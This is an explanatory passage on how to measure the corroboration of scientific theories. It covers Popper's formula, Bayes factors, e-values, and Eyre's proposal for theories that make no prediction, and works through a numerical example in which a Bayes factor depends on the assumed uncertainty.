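Popper's formula puts every hypothesis on the same scale, so scientists can use it to compare a theory of gravity with a claim about crows. But each score depends on p(*h*) and p(*e*), and Popper denied that logic alone could determine such probabilities for measurable quantities. Two scientists with different priors can therefore disagree about which of two theories is better corroborated, although the formula was supposed to avoid the subjectivity that Popper disliked in Bayesian methods.

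Bayes factors and weights of evidence compare two named hypotheses on the same evidence. If the evidence favours A over C by 20 to 1 and B over C by 5 to 1, it favours A over B by 4 to 1. Scientists usually need this kind of comparison when they choose between rival theories. The calculation doesn't work if each theory has been compared only with its own negation, because the negations are different hypotheses.

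E-values can show that a theory has done badly without requiring a prior, but they don't by themselves rank the theories that survive. One survivor may have a higher e-value than another just because the bets against it were better chosen. To compare two theories, a gambler can use the predictions of one to bet against the other. If both theories predict exact probabilities, the resulting e-value is again the likelihood ratio.

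All these measures are hard to apply when only one of two rival theories makes a prediction. Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, suggests treating the other theory as if it made a prediction with a very large or infinite uncertainty, so that it survives the observation but gains little corroboration. This works as a ranking, but the size of the advantage depends on the uncertainty chosen. Suppose the first theory predicts a value of 10 with a standard error of 1, and the observed value is 10. The Bayes factor in its favor is about 40 if the other theory's probability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, but about 400 if it is spread evenly from 0 to 1,000.

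Eyre also points out that any measure of corroboration depends on the estimated errors of the observations and predictions, so a score can change when scientists revise those estimates, even if the theory and the readings stay the same.
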